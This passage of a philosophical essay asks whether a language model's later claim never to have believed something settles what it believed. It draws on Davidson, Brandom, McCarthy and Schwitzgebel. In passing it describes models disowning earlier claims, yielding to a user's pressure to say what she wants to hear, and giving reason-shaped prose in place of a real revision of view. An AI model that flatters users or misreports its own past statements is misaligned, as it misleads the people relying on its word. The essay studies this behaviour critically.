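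Davidson does mention one way a present avowal can be evidence of a past attitude. A patient in psychoanalysis may come to avow an attitude she had not recognised, and analysts often regard this as the only solid evidence that she had it before. A defender of the model could say that it has similarly come to recognise that it disbelieved the myth all along. But the patient's hidden attitude is meant to explain things she did before she could avow it. Before its denial, the model's only relevant act was to assert the myth, and a hidden disbelief makes that harder to explain.

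### What the model has besides the transcript

People who report on their past beliefs have memories, which may include doubts they never voiced. A common objection to models' retrospective reports is that a model has only the transcript, which the user can read too. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, compares this to asking a woman to judge, from the style of a paragraph she wrote about elephants, whether she felt anxious while writing it. She may well get it right, but her method would work equally well on a stranger's paragraph.

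Taken literally, the objection is false, because the network also has the numbers it computed for earlier tokens, and these can carry information that the words don't show. The network may have come close to answering no when it said the Wall was visible, or it may have represented the claim as a popular myth. A later report could in principle draw on this information, which isn't available to a user who sees only the transcript.

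This advantage is smaller than the one that memory gives people, because the transcript and the weights fully determine the numbers, whoever wrote the answer. A second model that takes over a conversation computes numbers that reflect its own reading of the first model's words. By contrast, a witness who reads another witness's testimony doesn't acquire memories of the other witness's private thoughts.

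### How things seem to the subject

Dennett proposed a more cautious kind of deference, heterophenomenology, which he set out most fully in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). A researcher records what a subject says, interprets it as sincere assertion, and compiles a description of how things seem to the subject. The subject has the last word on this description, as a novelist does on what happens in her novel. But the subject has no such authority over what is going on inside her, which the researcher investigates separately.

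Dennett imagined a talking version of Shakey, an early robot that could tell boxes from pyramids. Its designers could have it explain how it did this by describing operations on strings of digits, by saying that it drew outlines in its mind's eye, or by saying that some things just looked boxy. Shakey would be using the same process whichever explanation it gave.

A researcher who applied this to the Great Wall exchange would make two entries. At the first answer, it seemed to the model that the Wall was visible from the Moon. At the later one, it seemed to the model that it had never thought so. The entries don't conflict, because the later one describes only how the past seemed to the model by then. The model keeps its authority, but only over how things seem to it at the time, so what it believed at first remains an open question. The earlier entry is the better guide to that belief because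 it records what the model said at the time. But it is a guide only if the first answer was sincere, which the researcher assumed when she interpreted it.

### When self-reports could count as evidence

Perez and Long are mainly interested in states that might matter morally, such as pain and desire, but much of their proposal applies equally to belief. They thought that models' self-reports in 2023 were no evidence of inner states, because models imitate what people write about themselves and human raters reward some self-descriptions over others. They suggest training a model to answer questions about itself that researchers can check, such as whether it knows the answer to a question or whether it wrote a given text. If the model then does well on checkable questions quite different from those it was trained on, researchers have some reason to trust its answers to questions that nobody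 can check.

Perez and Long would also test whether the model uses the relevant words competently, and whether it gives the same answer when researchers reword or repeat the question. Nearly identical models, such as two trained on the same examples in a different order, should give similar reports. Researchers should also look inside the network for states that could plausibly cause what it says. A model that fails these tests may still have the state in question. Perez and Long point out that a parrot may well feel pain even if it utters both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain".

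A model's reports about its past states face extra difficulties. A model that can't recognise its own text can't be sure whose belief it is reporting. Perez and Long also doubt that a model could reliably report what it felt when it was asked a question 1,000 turns earlier.

They add that contradictory reports may each be true in their own context. A model's states could change with its prompt, especially if it takes on different personas. Its reliability could change too, so it deserves more trust when told to be truthful than when told to be disingenuous. If a model says "I believe that the capital is Canberra" and later "I believe that it is Sydney", both reports may therefore be true. But if the first report was true, a later claim that "I never believed that it was Canberra" is false, because it is about the earlier context. The more a model's beliefs depend on context, the less we can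 learn about its past perspective from its present one.

### Confabulation

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence against human self-reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. They apparently came up with plausible explanations without access to the real one.

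A defender of first-person authority can reply that the shoppers knew which pair they preferred and were wrong only about why. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know their current evaluations and plans better than observers do. This reply supports the model's statements about what it believes now, but not its account of its past. "I was repeating a common story" is an explanation of why the model gave its first answer, and the shoppers were wrong about that kind of claim.

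Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman on memory for past opinions. High school students gave their views on busing to integrate schools. A week or two later they joined a discussion in which a well-prepared student argued for the opposite view, and many were persuaded. Those students then remembered their original opinions as much closer to their new ones than they really were, even though they knew the experimenters could check. If a model changes its answer, its report that it never believed the old one could be wrong in the same way.

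Asking for reasons can change the attitude being explained. Gertler cites work by Wilson and Dolores Kraft on people who explain their feelings about a romantic partner. These people tend to give reasons that are easy to put into words, and their feelings often shift to match. Asking a model to explain its first answer may likewise change its later reports about its belief.

People still trust one another's memories despite such findings. But they can check those memories against diaries, other witnesses and later behaviour, so their trust doesn't rest on the speaker's word alone.

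### Whether anyone is there to remember

Zakharova argues that models can't introspect, because introspection takes time and needs a subject who lasts through it. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a person persists through psychological connections, such as memories and lasting beliefs, that have the right kind of cause. Zakharova draws on Jonathan Birch's point that each step in a conversation with a chatbot is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre. On this account, the link between the steps is a written record that the system reads each time. If she is right, whatever gave the first answer no longer exists by the time the model outputs "I never believed it."

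Stored computations are a partial reply because they let the states behind an earlier answer affect a later one directly, not only through the text. But the system could discard the stored numbers and rebuild them from the text, so it is unclear whether this is the right kind of cause. Zakharova also concedes that a subject lasting for only one processing step could conceivably introspect. That might support something like a present avowal, though even "I believe that p" takes several steps to produce. It wouldn't support a retrospective report, in which the speaker claims to be the same subject that answered before.

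Another of her arguments starts from the point that a person who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder whether the hunger is hers or someone else's. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model that infers an earlier belief from the transcript lacks this immunity, since the text might be someone else's, but so does a person reading an unsigned diary that might be hers. A defender can therefore accept the argument for reports based on the transcript and deny that it applies to an avowal the model reaches by considering whether p. If no subject persists between the two answers, the later report might still be true, but it would have the standing of testimony about someone else.

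### What this view implies for the four cases

If the model's latest word were final, whatever it now said about its past would be true. Davidson, Evans and Moran support at most the narrower view that, if the model has beliefs, we should presume it is right when it sincerely says what it currently believes. Other evidence can overturn this presumption. The same presumption applies when the model sincerely asserts p, because both "p" and "I believe that p" come from considering whether p is true.

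In the pressured-answer case, if the model's first answer was sincere, we should presume that it initially believed Australia's capital was Canberra. Its later claim that it never believed this has no special authority and conflicts with what it said at the time. Its agreement that the capital was Sydney shows a new belief only if the agreement was sincere, and the model may just have been giving in to an irritated user.

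Deference works best in the case of the two names. The model's later statement that it took Okafor and Mensah for two people fits the answers it gave while reading the files. The model has authority over the terms in which it thought of Ruth but not over whom its belief was about, so it can't overrule the de re report that it believed of Okafor that she approved the payment.

When someone else inserted the earlier answer, that answer isn't the model's own report of what it believed. If the model now says "I never believed that", it may be right, but it has authority only over its present rejection of the claim. It could also wrongly say "Yes, I believed that when I wrote it", and anyone who treated this as final would attribute a belief to the model because of a sentence that someone else typed.

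In the role-play case, the model stops speaking as Darwin and says that it doesn't believe in the aether. If it is sincere, we should presume that it is right about what it believes now, but it doesn't follow that it never believed in the aether. Sincerity is harder to establish here than in the other cases because we need to know which voice expresses the model's own beliefs, and if we ask, the answer will come in one of those voices.

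## The view that public commitments settle it

When someone says that a shop is shut, other people act on it, and they can fairly complain if she later denies saying it. The American philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of language on this, mainly in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his account, to assert something is to undertake a commitment, and to ascribe a belief to someone is to attribute a commitment to her. On this view, the model's belief when it gave its first answer depends on the commitment it publicly undertook, regardless of what was happening inside the network.

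### Keeping score

According to Brandom (2015), in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, a speaker who asserts p permits others to repeat p on her authority and takes on the responsibility of justifying p if someone suitably challenges her. She can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. For example, if she says that she will work in her office all day tomorrow and also that she will drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon, she is committed to both claims but entitled to neither, because each rules out the other.

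Brandom calls keeping track of these statuses scorekeeping. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, describes the simplest score as a list of the claims a speaker is committed to, with a star beside each one she is entitled to. A scorekeeper updates the list using three relations between claims:

- p preserves commitment to q if anyone committed to p counts as committed to q.
- p preserves entitlement to q if anyone entitled to p counts as entitled to q, unless something else she is committed to rules q out.
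- p and q are incompatible if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other.

In MacFarlane's example, Tom says that boysenberries are red. Jill, who is keeping score, lists him as committed to their being red and also to their being coloured. If Tom has already said that they are blue, she leaves both of his claims on the list and stars neither.

Jill applies her own view of what follows from what, so Tom may be committed to things he has never thought of. Brandom therefore distinguishes two senses of "belief". In the narrow sense, people believe only what they would sincerely avow, and their avowals have authority. In the wide sense, they also believe whatever follows from their commitments, whether or not they realise it.

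### Whose terms a report uses

Loeffler (2013), in *Belief ascriptions and social externalism*, reconstructs how Brandom derives the de dicto and de re readings from scorekeeping. Each participant keeps a separate record for each speaker, including the substitutions that speaker accepts. Suppose Ann knows that water is H2O and Jones doesn't. Ann will infer "H2O quenches thirst" from "water quenches thirst", and her record for Jones shows that he won't.

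If Ann reports de dicto that Jones believes that water quenches thirst, she uses only words that Jones would acknowledge as expressing his commitment. If she reports de re that Jones believes of water that it quenches thirst, she describes the substance in terms she accepts herself. She may then replace "water" with "H2O" and hold Jones to the result even if he would reject it. Brandom thinks the two reports describe a single belief from two points of view.

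Loeffler notes that the contrast disappears when people report their own beliefs, because the ascriber and the believer accept the same substitutions. But it can return when someone reports a past belief. A model that has since learned that Okafor is Mensah accepts a substitution that it rejected earlier. To report its earlier belief, it has to choose between its old terms and its new ones, much as another person reporting that belief would.

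Loeffler also uses a case from the philosopher Tyler Burge to argue that Brandom misdescribes ordinary de dicto reports. Bert has arthritis in his joints and thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and Bert gives up the idea. It seems true that Bert believed he had arthritis in his thigh. When we report that belief, we use "arthritis" in its standard sense, although we know that Bert understood it differently. On Brandom's account, we should be using it in Bert's sense.

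The objection damages Brandom's explanation of de dicto reports more than his account of assertion. Bert's remark committed him to a claim about arthritis as doctors understand it, which is why the doctor could correct him and why he accepted the correction. A model that misuses a technical term can likewise be committed to a false claim about the standard notion, even if it would have worded the claim differently if given the correct definition.

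### The Great Wall exchange as a scorecard

Suppose the user who asked about the Great Wall objects that it is only a few metres wide, far too narrow to see from the Moon. The model withdraws its claim and then says it never believed the claim. The table shows the user's record of the model's commitments.

| Move | The model's commitments now | Entitled? | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asserts that the Wall is visible from the Moon. | The Wall is visible from the Moon. Something people built is visible from the Moon. | Yes, by default | Committed from this move on |
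| The user objects that the Wall is too narrow. | The same two claims | No, unless the model answers the objection | Still committed |
| The model withdraws its claim. | Neither claim | Nothing to be entitled to | Committed during the first two moves, but no longer |
| The model says that it never believed the claim. | It was never committed to the claim about the Wall. | No | Conflicts with the first two moves |

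The first assertion gets a star because Brandom gives competent speakers default entitlement to what they assert. An astronomer reading along might withhold the star, but she would list the same commitments. MacFarlane explains that a speaker can regain entitlement by giving a good reason or by deferring to someone else, so the model could have regained it by citing a source.

A retraction withdraws a commitment, which MacFarlane describes as un-undertaking it. The claim comes off the speaker's list of commitments, along with anything that was there only because it followed from the claim. The speaker was still committed to the claim before retracting it, just as someone who has paid off a debt did once owe it.

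The model's denial is also an assertion, so it goes on the scorecard like any other. If believing something means being committed to it, "I never believed that" means "I was never committed to that". The user can point to the first answer as evidence against this, and the model can't rebut it. By Brandom's rules, the model then loses its authority on the point, and nobody should repeat the denial on its word. It could correct this by admitting that it made the claim and was wrong. It could also argue that the first answer was never an assertion, for example because the user had asked for popular myths, but in this exchange she had asked a plain question about what an astronaut could see.

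### What the scorecard leaves out

On this view, anyone can work out from the transcript alone what the model believes, whether or not the network kept any trace of its earlier state. The view also handles inconsistency well. Brandom points out that theories which define a belief by what it causes have trouble with incompatible beliefs, because nobody can be in two states that cause incompatible behaviour. But people can easily undertake incompatible commitments, just as they sometimes make incompatible promises.

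One problem with this view is that people can commit themselves to claims they don't believe. A seller who says a roof is sound when she knows it leaks is as committed to that claim as an honest seller would be. If ascribing a belief only meant attributing a commitment, she would believe what she said, and nobody could lie. A defender can answer that she doesn't believe it in Brandom's narrow sense, because she wouldn't sincerely avow that the roof is sound. This seems right, but the buyer's scorecard doesn't show whether she was sincere. The defender is therefore relying on the kind of fact that the scorecard was supposed to replace, and anyone who wants to measure whether models lie needs that kind of fact too.

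A person can also believe something she says without being committed to it. An actor doesn't assert her lines, so they commit her to nothing, but she might still believe some of them, such as one that places Rome in Italy. A scorecard that leaves out the whole performance records her commitments accurately but doesn't show which lines she believes.

MacFarlane points out that the scorecard also leaves out a speaker's grounds. If someone challenges Tom's claim that an apple is ripe, he can reply that it is a Winesap and that it is red. A scorekeeper who accepts the inference will then treat him as entitled to the claim again, even if he had never connected the apple's colour with its ripeness. A reason that a model makes up afterwards would restore its entitlement in the same way. That is fine for someone deciding whether to rely on the claim, but it doesn't help anyone find out why the model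 made it.

The notion of commitment is also disputed. Brandom treats commitment and entitlement as analogous to obligation and permission. *Making "Reasons" Explicit* (2009) argues that this can't be right, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. It proposes replacing commitments in Brandom's account with acknowledgements of commitments. Under this change, the Great Wall verdict would stay the same, because the model openly acknowledged the claim in its first answer, but it would be harder to hold a speaker to consequences she never noticed.

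### Can a model hold a commitment?

The scorecard applies only if the model has made an assertion. Brandom contrasts a parrot trained to squawk "That's red!" at red things with a person who reports that something is red. Both respond reliably to the colour, but only the person's remark can serve as a reason for further claims, and only she has to justify it if someone objects. Unlike the parrot, a chat model that says a ball is red will usually agree that the ball is coloured, deny that it is blue, and offer reasons when questioned.

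Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think Brandom's theory suits language models because it explains what sentences mean by their role in inference and treats the norms of language as more basic than the contents of minds. We can therefore apply the theory to models without first deciding whether they have intentions. Arai and Tsugawa find a source of norms in the human rankings that developers use in post-training.

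Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject this view's starting point in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*. They argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning, which would leave a model's output with none. Leighton replies in *Do LLMs Speak?* that maps and diagrams have no intentions either, yet people draw conclusions from them and check them for accuracy. This is a good reply about meaning, but it doesn't show that a model has commitments. A map can be wrong about where a river is, but we don't think it owes anyone a justification. Even if inferential role is enough to give a model's sentences meaning, the model may not be responsible for justifying them.

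Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that language models don't undertake commitments, because following a rule takes more than behaving in line with it. Children learn to speak among people who treat their remarks as right or wrong and hold them to what they have said, whereas training, even with human feedback, tunes a model to reproduce statistical patterns. Sambrotta therefore calls models' outputs simulated assertions. A model can give reasons and take claims back without anyone having undertaken a commitment. Users are playing a kind of make-believe, in which they treat the output as if a responsible speaker had produced it. Sambrotta rejects the comparison to a press officer, who speaks for someone else, because usually no identifiable person stands behind a model's content. Sambrotta also rejects the comparison to a young child with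 a partial grasp of the norms.

A defender can reply that Brandom's theory requires less. He holds that people create the norms of a language by how they treat one another, and that the penalty for failing to justify a claim is simply losing the authority to make it. Users treat models as answerable for their claims, and a model that keeps getting things wrong loses its authority with them. Sambrotta could answer that people also stop trusting a broken thermometer. As Rousse also held, what matters is whether the model treats its earlier claims as its own, and researchers can at least partly test this.

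In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad describes giving two prompts to a version of Claude Sonnet in November 2025. The first asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model favored regulation over a ban because adults should be free to choose and such companions can give "genuine comfort" but also carry risks. The second prompt had it reconsider the question in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model accepted the terms but kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that it never explained why this kind of exploitation should call only for regulation.

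The third prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found the companions made users more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. The model acknowledged a "significant tension" with what it had said and conceded that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said that its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how someone should revise a view without revising its own, and calls the result reason-shaped prose.

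The experiment is a single conversation and doesn't clearly show this. The studies were invented for the test, so a careful speaker might also have kept her answer conditional. The two claims are also more compatible than Muhammad's argument requires, since people can take real comfort in something that harms them over the years, as many drinkers do. Muhammad considers the objection that people hedge in the same way and replies that others can hold a person to her earlier words, and that she can treat her revision as binding from then on. In the model's case, the reader supplies most of the continuity. This argument is better than the test, though within one conversation the earlier words remain in the model's context and a user can quote them back.

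Leighton takes a position between the two sides, arguing that models respond to norms but don't own them. They adjust when someone corrects them and repair misunderstandings, but they don't treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable. On this view, a user can keep a scorecard on a model and use it to decide what to rely on, but the entries are not commitments in Brandom's full sense. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, gives a reason to track assertion and accountability in any case: a model can refer to something successfully and still produce false or unstable claims about it.

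So far the critics have the stronger argument about full commitment, because the defenders have mainly shown that models' sentences have meanings and that models react to correction. So although a transcript can show that a model's "I never said that" is false, it can't alone show that "I never believed that" is false, because on this view that denial is false only if the model was committed to the claim.

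### The four cases on the scorecard

If models can hold commitments, the model in the **pressured answer** was committed to Canberra, and it is wrong to say that it never believed this. It also didn't need to withdraw, because on Brandom's account a challenge counts only if the challenger is at least as entitled to her claim as the speaker is to his, and the user has only repeated herself. When the model agrees on Sydney, it becomes committed to Sydney, even if its agreement is half-hearted.

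With **the two names**, the verdict depends on who keeps score. A user who thinks Okafor and Mensah are different women lists the model as committed to two claims, that Mensah approved the payment and that Okafor did not, and stars both. A colleague who knows they are the same woman lists both claims but stars neither, because they are incompatible. She needn't blame the model, since Brandom allows that people can hold incompatible commitments through no fault of their own. Her de re report about Okafor is still true, even though the model would not have put it that way.

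In the inserted-answer case, the model didn't assert the claim, so it is right to deny believing it. A user who doesn't know about the insertion will mistakenly attribute the claim to the model, and the developer can correct her. But if the model defends the claim when she asks whether it is sure, it is committed to the claim from then on. A handover between two models is less clear. A clerk who takes over a colleague's files may have to honour letters that she didn't write and never believed, because they commit the firm. A user could similarly hold the service to the first model's answer without supposing that the second model ever believed it.

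This view handles **role-play** more easily than the view that the model's own word settles the matter. We only have to work out whether the user and the model were both treating the conversation as a performance, not which voice is really the model's. If the user asked the model to play Darwin in 1882, what it said about the aether in that role didn't commit it to anything, and it can drop the role without withdrawing anything. If she stops and asks whether the aether really exists, and the model says yes in its ordinary voice, it is committed to that answer. It can't get out of this later by saying that it was still playing Darwin, because she had no way of knowing that.

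## The view that the whole pattern of behaviour settles it

If a seller says her roof is sound but keeps buckets in the attic and has asked a roofer for a quote, she evidently doesn't believe the roof is sound, whatever she has committed herself to. Interpretivists think all belief works like this. On their view, to believe something is to behave, overall, in a way best interpreted as believing it. That behaviour includes what a person would do in situations that never arise. What she says about her own beliefs is evidence like anything else she does.

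### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy applied this way of thinking to machines. He thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes something if this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat, which he said could believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about unrelated subjects or about its own beliefs. He admitted that we can understand thermostats without ascribing beliefs to them, and that he was partly trying to provoke people. A more practical example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it won't run someone's program, it may believe that he has used up his quota or has just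 had his turn. A technician can often test these hypotheses while knowing very little about the code.

McCarthy argued that attributing beliefs to a machine can be useful even to someone who has its full program listing. His example was an imaginary world built in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to simple rules. The robots in this world know its rules and its exact starting state, but they can't simulate it as fast as it runs, so they can't calculate in advance what their neighbours will do. McCarthy claimed, without proof, that a successful robot would have to assume that the others do what they believe will achieve their goals.

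He didn't try to define beliefs one at a time. Let B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. McCarthy asked what makes a whole assignment B a good one, and gave conditions that include these:

- The beliefs include the obvious consequences of other beliefs.
- They change for good reasons, such as inference, observation or a message from someone else, and not too quickly.
- They are as consistent as possible.
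- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- Its assertions are among its beliefs, unless we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.
- We ascribe no more beliefs than we need to account for what it does.

The sentences p belong to the ascriber's language, and McCarthy didn't assume that the machine represents them in any form. But he was not a strict behaviourist. He pointed out that someone may think you are thick-headed and be too polite to say so, and he wanted a good B to account for changes in a machine's internal state as well as its outputs.

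### Dennett's stance and Davidson's charity

Dennett had described a similar strategy in 1971 and called it the intentional stance. His example was a chess-playing computer. Its opponents predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then asking what a rational player would do. In principle, they could instead predict the move from the computer's program or the physics of its circuits. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by taking the intentional stance is a believer.

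Davidson's version is about understanding speech. In his 1973 essay *Radical Interpretation*, he imagines an interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language. She notices that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him, and guesses that the sentence means that it is raining. But which sentences Kurt holds true depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, and she knows neither. In another of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails by and your companion calls it a handsome yawl. He may have misjudged the position of the boat's second mast, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch.

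Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and consistent by her standards, and prefers interpretations that make him so. She needs this assumption because, if an interpretation makes Kurt wrong about almost everything, she has no reason to think that she has found his beliefs at all. She can identify particular errors only because most of what he believes makes sense to her.

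Even a charitable interpretation of the Great Wall exchange has to attribute some fault to the model if it attributes beliefs to it. Either the model was wrong about the Wall, or it was wrong about its own past, or it was insincere at some point. The interpreter has to work out which of these makes the best sense of everything else the model does.

### How much a later report counts

For an interpretivist, "I never believed it" is one more piece of behaviour, and it counts to the extent that it helps us predict the rest. We can make this more precise by comparing two probabilities:

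P(the model says this | it believed p)

P(the model says this | it did not believe p)

If a model is equally likely to disown an earlier statement whether or not it believed it, the denial is no evidence either way. Suppose a model disowns nine out of ten errors that users point out, regardless of how it behaved before. From its denial we learn how it responds to correction and almost nothing about what it believed earlier. The denial would be better evidence if the model disowned only certain errors, and those were the ones it avoided in other settings.

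By McCarthy's conditions, the model's first answer about the Wall counts as a belief unless we ascribe a goal that explains why it would say something it disbelieved. Its later explanation, that it was repeating a common story, suggests such a goal, perhaps to tell users what they expect to hear. If it has that goal, it should repeat the myth to someone making small talk but not to a teacher marking a geography exam. If it believed the myth, it should give the teacher the same wrong answer, and include the Wall when asked what an astronaut should photograph from the Moon.

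Interpretivists have always relied on claims about what a subject would have done in other circumstances. Many of those claims are easy to check for language models. An investigator can restart the model from the point just before its first answer, ask it a different question, and repeat this as often as she likes, which nobody can do with a human witness.

### Are language models interpretable as believers?

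In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretivists hold that this is all there is to believing p. Chalmers uses their definition but leaves open whether they are right, and elsewhere gives weight to internal states. The term "quasi-belief" lets people ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux without first agreeing on whether models have minds. Chalmers ascribes quasi-beliefs to individual conversation threads.

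Chalmers answers the objection that models behave too unstably to be interpreted this way by saying that a core of consistency is enough. A model may be so inconsistent on some subjects that it has no quasi-beliefs about them, and still have many about others. This seems right, so we have to examine each conflict separately. A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital however we ask still has the quasi-belief after a single lapse under pressure. If its answers about some obscure treaty change with every rewording, it may have had no quasi-belief about the treaty for its later report to get right or wrong. But even a model with a consistent core may not behave like a human believer in an unfamiliar setting.

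In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) offer evidence from names that models invent. Their opponents think a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on human writing without having beliefs. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet because an author once used it to refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a completely new sentence can get its meaning this way, if the model takes its words from human writing and reliably preserves what makes that writing intelligible.

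The reference of an invented name is harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and state true facts about the person without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was arrested and executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is apparently Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses. Its reference also doesn't seem to depend on the prompt writer's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same instructions.

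The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts how it would answer further questions about Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretivism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs and intentions. They assume models can do such tasks reliably and leave systematic testing to others.

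The example also shows how an interpreter can check a retrospective report. Suppose the model later said it had meant Danton all along. Danton went to the guillotine in April 1794, months before the Thermidorian Reaction, so that report would fit the clues badly. If the model said it had meant Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day, the report would fit the clues much better.

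Beliefs should also guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They find that the way models play games suggests the kind of planning that belief and desire require, but they don't consider the evidence decisive. An interpreter has more evidence about a model that edits files or books tickets than about one that only answers questions, because she can compare what it says with what it does.

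### Degrees of confidence

Researchers often report that a model is, say, 75% confident in a claim. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that most of them mean this literally. The claims are about things like who directed *Fight Club*, so the percentage can't just describe which word is likely to come next. Researchers also want models to be honest about how sure they are, not just to produce a useful number, and they worry that a model might merely imitate someone whose confidence is well judged. That worry makes sense only if the model has confidence of its own that the imitation could misrepresent.

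Keeling and Street take these researchers to mean that confidence is a real mental state that helps cause the model's behaviour. They find it plausible that models have such states but think the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a model that moves through a simulated space by text commands can describe the layout afterwards. Degrees of confidence about the layout could explain this, but so could statistical patterns in language. An interpretivist would reply that both explanations may be correct. As Lederman and Mahowald point out, physics can presumably explain why someone buys a cup of coffee, but we can still explain it by saying she wanted one.

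Measuring the confidence is another problem. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose asking the model whether p and calculating

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent)),

where assent covers "yes", "sure" and their equivalents, and dissent covers "no" and its equivalents. If a model gives 60% of its probability to assent, 15% to dissent and the rest to evasions, its credence is 0.6/0.75, or 80%. Keeling and Street reject this formula because it ignores answers such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to p. The result also changes when researchers reword the question.

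Researchers can instead sample many answers and count how often each one appears. But the counts depend on the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more or less predictable, and a model's beliefs presumably don't change with the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the model's full range of outputs. They still see no established reason why the resulting frequencies should match the model's confidence.

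Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their formula measures only revealed belief and would fail for a model that can lie. This is a serious limit when a user pressures a model to change its answer. If the formula gives a credence in Sydney that rises from 2% to 90% as the user becomes irritated, the model may have been persuaded, or it may have become more willing to say what she wants to hear.

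### When an inconsistency is a fault

If a person believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't, she is irrational. A toaster can't be irrational, because norms of rationality don't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues call such things arational and ask whether language models are arational too. An inconsistency is a fault in an irrational believer, but in an arational system it is a reason to stop attributing beliefs to it.

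Hofweber and colleagues decide whether a model's internal states are beliefs by asking what those states are for. A belief is defective if it is false, whatever its other benefits, but imagining that you are a head chef isn't defective just because you aren't one. In a model that has only been pretrained, internal states are for predicting text. A false picture of the world that improved those predictions would not be defective, so they deny that such states are beliefs. They also see no reason to demand consistency from a system whose task is to model inconsistent writing. But if developers then train the model to be truthful, truth can become part of what its states are for. The states may then be beliefs, and they ought to be consistent.

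A 1998 argument by the philosopher James Joyce extends this to degrees of confidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.7 in not-p. We can score its inaccuracy by adding the squared distances from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Whether or not p is true, the score is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Credences of 0.5 in each would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The incoherent credences are therefore less accurate either way, so a system that aims at the truth has a reason to avoid them.

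This reasoning goes beyond the pattern of behaviour because it appeals to what training selected the model's states to do. Davidson would reach a similar conclusion more directly. He would treat a few contradictions among many sensible answers as the mistakes of a model that has beliefs, but if the model contradicted itself throughout its answers, he would deny that it had any beliefs.

A particular inconsistency is hard to classify in practice because a chat model has had both kinds of training. When it contradicts itself, it may be falling short of coherence, or it may be correctly modelling the contradictory text it learned from. Hofweber and colleagues think researchers can distinguish the two only by training models on text whose consistency they control.

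Their norms also apply only to beliefs that a model has at the same time. They don't think norms for changing beliefs apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. If they are right, we can't call a model irrational merely for changing its answer from Canberra to Sydney. This seems too lenient for a chat model. McCarthy counted messages from others as a proper source of new beliefs, and an interpreter can distinguish a model that changes its answer when given an atlas entry from one that changes it when someone shouts.

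### Between believing and not believing

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that a subject can be in between believing a claim and not believing it, whereas so far we have assumed that the model either believed the claim or didn't. He holds that believing a claim means having, closely enough, the dispositions we expect of someone who believes it. Such a person tends to assert the claim, act on it, draw conclusions from it, and feel surprised if it turns out to be false. A subject can have some of these dispositions and lack others. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But she is more surprised when a Black student makes a clever remark than when a white student does, and Black students never look bright to her. He thinks that she is in between believing and not believing that they are equally intelligent,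 and that once we have described her dispositions, there is no further question about what she really believes.

A model could easily have mixed dispositions. It might tell anyone who asks that the Great Wall is invisible from the Moon, yet include the Wall in a sightseeing guide for lunar tourists. If its dispositions were already mixed when it gave its first answer, then "I never believed it" is neither plainly true nor plainly false, and the first answer was not clearly a lie or clearly an honest mistake. Anyone who wants to know what went wrong should look at the model's individual dispositions.

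This account shouldn't be used to treat every conflict as a borderline case. A subject who believed p on Monday and rejected it on Tuesday was not in between on either day. Schwitzgebel also accepts that circumstances can excuse a missing disposition. A spy who conceals what she knows still believes it, and a model whose operator has told it not to discuss a topic might likewise still have beliefs about it. His account includes dispositions to feel, so a model that feels nothing could fit it only in part. An interpretivist can leave out the feelings and still hold that belief has borderline cases.

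### Rival interpretations

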